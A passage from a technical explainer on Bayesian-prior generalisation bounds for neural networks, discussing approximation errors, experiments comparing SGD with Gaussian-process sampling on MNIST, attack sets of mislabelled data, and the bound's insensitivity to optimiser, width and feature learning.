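The values in these experiments are estimates of the bound, and the theorem does not cover their errors. For most architectures, Valle-Pérez and Louis estimated the covariance from the outputs of randomly initialised networks. They then approximated p with expectation propagation, which replaces the sign condition at each input with a Gaussian factor. In their experience, this approximation seems to introduce systematic errors that follow a power law in N, so it can change the slope of the curve as well as its height.

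One way to check the approximation is to generate random networks and count how many fit the training set, as *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) does. This uses neither a Gaussian process nor expectation propagation. But a random labelling matches N labels with probability 1/2^N, which is about one in a billion at N = 30. Random networks are more likely to fit structured data, yet in the example above p was e^(−108) at N = 1,000. Counting therefore cannot test the approximation at the sample sizes of a learning curve.

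### From random sampling to gradient descent

The theorem applies to a function drawn from Q, but in practice networks aren't trained by drawing random ones until one fits. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues measured how much this difference matters. They trained a fully connected network to tell odd from even digits on 10,000 MNIST images, a million times from different random initialisations. They recorded how each trained network labelled 100 test images, and compared how often each labelling occurred with its frequency in a million draws from the Gaussian process.

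The average error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the Gaussian process. The two methods shared 913 labellings, which accounted for 97.7 per cent of the SGD runs and 99.96 per cent of the Gaussian-process draws. The frequencies of individual labellings typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The tangent kernel matched SGD less closely, since its labellings covered only 65.8 per cent of the SGD runs.

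A moderate mismatch between SGD and Q loosens the bound only slightly. If SGD reaches any set of functions at most c times as often as Q does, replacing γ with γ/c restores the guarantee and adds ln c to the numerator. With c = 10 and N = 10,000, this raises the bound by about 0.02 percentage points. But the experiment puts no upper limit on c for the 2.3 per cent of SGD runs whose labellings never appeared among the million draws.

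Theorists disagree about how closely SGD matches Bayesian sampling. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material. They conclude that, with reasonable settings, SGD settles locally into a modified form of the Bayesian distribution over weights. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) says the strong claim, that training samples from the Bayesian distribution, is likely false for real networks.

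An experimenter can also break the match on purpose by adding mislabelled examples, called an attack set, to steer training towards a network that fits the original training set but has a high test error. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) points out that p for the original set does not change, so the bound does not reflect the higher error. This does not contradict the theorem, because random sampling would rarely produce such a network.

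### Optimisers, width and learned features

Because p depends only on the data and the architecture, the bound is the same for every optimiser, learning rate and training time. Zhang and Louis consider this an advantage over norms of the trained weights. On Fashion-MNIST, lowering Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised one such norm from about 0.1 to over 100,000 at small N, although the test error hardly changed. But the bound does not reflect real differences between optimisers, so it cannot be used to choose between them.

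Similarly, the computed bound does not depend on width because the Gaussian process describes an infinitely wide network. The theorem holds at any width, and Valle-Pérez and Louis suggest that finite-width corrections to the Gaussian process might supply the missing dependence.

The bound's hardest case is a network that changes its features during training. The bound limits the error of functions drawn from Q, so on average it cannot fall faster than the Gaussian process's learning curve. On the photographs of dogs and horses, the network's error fell faster than that of its tangent kernel. If the Gaussian process's error falls as slowly as the tangent kernel's there, the bound will also fall more slowly than the network's error. Zhang and Louis acknowledge this limit, and add that the prior may be badly wrong for networks trained with heavy data augmentation. Where that is likely, they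 recommend repeating their tests to see whether the bound still follows the error.
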